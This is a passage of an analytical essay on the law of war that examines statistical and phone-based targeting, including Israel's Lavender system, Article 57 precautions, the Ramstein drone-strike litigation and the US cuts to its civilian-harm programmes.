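The third step is the strongest part of the argument. B., the officer who said he trusted a statistical system more than a grieving soldier, had a reasonable concern. If exhausted officers were wrong about 200 people in every 1,000 and the software about 100, an army that insisted on unaided human judgment would make 100 more mistakes per 1,000 people. The law does not rule out statistical evidence either. According to Just Security, there is no inherent legal difference between a program's output and an informant's report, since both can be wrong. Legality depends on how much weight people give such evidence and what else they do.

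But the fifth step doesn't follow from the other four. The comparison shows that the software does better than a tired officer working alone, but not that the software alone does better than the software followed by a useful check. Article 57 requires an army to make that check if it is feasible, however good the software's average results are. For example, Goodman and Jinks suggest listening to a call before the strike to find out who is using the phone.

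An average can also hide weak cases. In an invented example, a system marks 1,000 people and is right about 900.

| Evidence against each person | People marked | Fighters | People wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 800 | 784 (98%) | 16 |
| Weak | 200 | 116 (58%) | 84 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 100 |

An officer who can see that a man belongs to the weak group can't use the 90% average to settle the doubt about him, because Article 50 protects each person individually. If the army left out the weak group until it had better evidence, it would postpone 116 strikes on fighters and avoid 84 of the 100 mistakes. If nobody could separate the two groups, the average might be the best available estimate for everyone, but the army would still have to make all feasible checks.

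Which precautions are feasible depends partly on what an army has chosen to fund. Just Security warns that if an army invests heavily in finding targets but little in recognising civilians, precautions can later look impractical. An army shouldn't be able to excuse a 20-second review simply because it never hired enough reviewers. In a real emergency, though, it has to use the people and tools it has.

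Legal review has similar limits. Elliott estimates that about ten Israeli lawyers were available at a time to review targets in the first week of the Gaza war, when the air force was striking 36 an hour. That is nearly 17 minutes of a lawyer's time per target. Elliott doubts this is enough for a careful review, but it is more than enough to ask when someone last heard the named man using the phone. Cox, the former US military lawyer who criticised Elliott's article, says that not every target needs a lawyer's review. But he also says that concerns he raised in reviews several times prevented strikes that would have killed civilians, which is a good argument for legal review where possible.

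Human Rights Watch says Israeli forces would be violating the laws of war, and could be committing war crimes, if they acted on Lavender's output without sufficient scrutiny and harmed civilians. It also argues that scoring people this way undermines the presumption that they are civilians. The second claim is too broad, because analysts who use a score only to decide whom to study next aren't presuming that anyone is a fighter. The presumption is at risk when they rely on a high score instead of studying the person. The Israeli military says its rules forbid using Lavender as the only basis for an attack.

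### The Ramstein judgment

Faisal bin Ali Jaber, a Yemeni engineer, asked courts to examine the strike that killed two of his relatives in August 2012. According to E-International Relations' *Death by Data*, his brother-in-law Salem, an imam, had preached against al-Qaeda. Three strangers then came to speak to Salem, and a drone killed all three, along with Salem and Jaber's nephew Waleed, a policeman. The article calls it a likely signature strike, but the US government has never explained how it chose the target. A US appeals court rejected Jaber's case in 2017 because it considered it a political question.

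Jaber also sued Germany because the United States used Ramstein, its air base there, for drone operations in Yemen. In 2019 a German appeal court held that at least some of the strikes were incompatible with international law and that Germany had to do more to prevent unlawful ones. A higher court overturned that ruling in 2020, and in July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint against the reversal.

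The constitutional judges held that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if there is a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law, but they found no such danger. They considered in general terms how the United States distinguishes lawful targets from civilians, but set no standard for attributing a phone to someone or verifying who is holding it. A single misattribution, even a careless one, wouldn't meet their test of systematic violations.

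### Honest mistakes and the duty to investigate

A commander who takes all feasible precautions and reasonably believes that the target is a fighter doesn't break the law if that person turns out to be a civilian. *A Rejoinder from Jenks and Corn re U.S. SIGINT Based Targeting* stresses that a bad outcome doesn't by itself prove an unreasonable decision. Otherwise commanders would be liable for errors that nobody could have discovered.

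Under the International Criminal Court's statute, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker does it intentionally, so an honest belief that the target was a fighter, even an unreasonable one, will usually prevent a conviction. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia counted recklessness as well. But even if no individual has committed a crime, the attacking state may have failed in its duty to take precautions.

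The unit that killed Zabet Amanullah no doubt believed he was Muhammad Amin, but nobody had checked whether a real Zabet Amanullah existed. On the public evidence, that looks like a failure to make a feasible check, although no court has ruled on it.

What counts as reasonable also changes as an army learns. The first time a strike aimed at a man kills his brother, who was carrying the man's phone, commanders may have had no reason to expect it. After 50 such cases they should expect it, and someone who approves a strike still assuming that the phone is with its usual user has a much weaker excuse.

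States must investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces, but the laws of war don't clearly require a full investigation of every civilian death. Human rights law generally requires more where it applies. *Death by Data* argues that "feasible" precautions should include, at a minimum, independent investigations after strikes, because without them an attacker can't learn from its mistakes. Since an investigation can only be a precaution for later strikes, this argument is strongest when an army uses the same method many times.

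If an army investigates only after receiving a credible allegation, it will overlook cases where it killed the wrong person but recorded a success, especially if the victim's family doesn't know the army was tracking a phone. An army that relies on phones to identify targets therefore has good reason to also check a sample of apparently successful strikes.

The United States has recently reduced its ability to do such work. The Pentagon launched a programme in 2022 to reduce and respond to civilian harm, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). The Pentagon also cut key staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work (Turse, 2026, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*). Members of Congress warned that the administration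 might be breaking the law (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*).

Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that Hegseth made the cuts to the civilian-protection programme against senior officers' advice. They report that US forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since then, and that the reaction may lead the Pentagon to restore part of the programme. The deaths don't show how many people the programme would have saved. For phone-based strikes, a restored programme would need records of whom the military meant to hit, why it thought that person had the phone, and who died.
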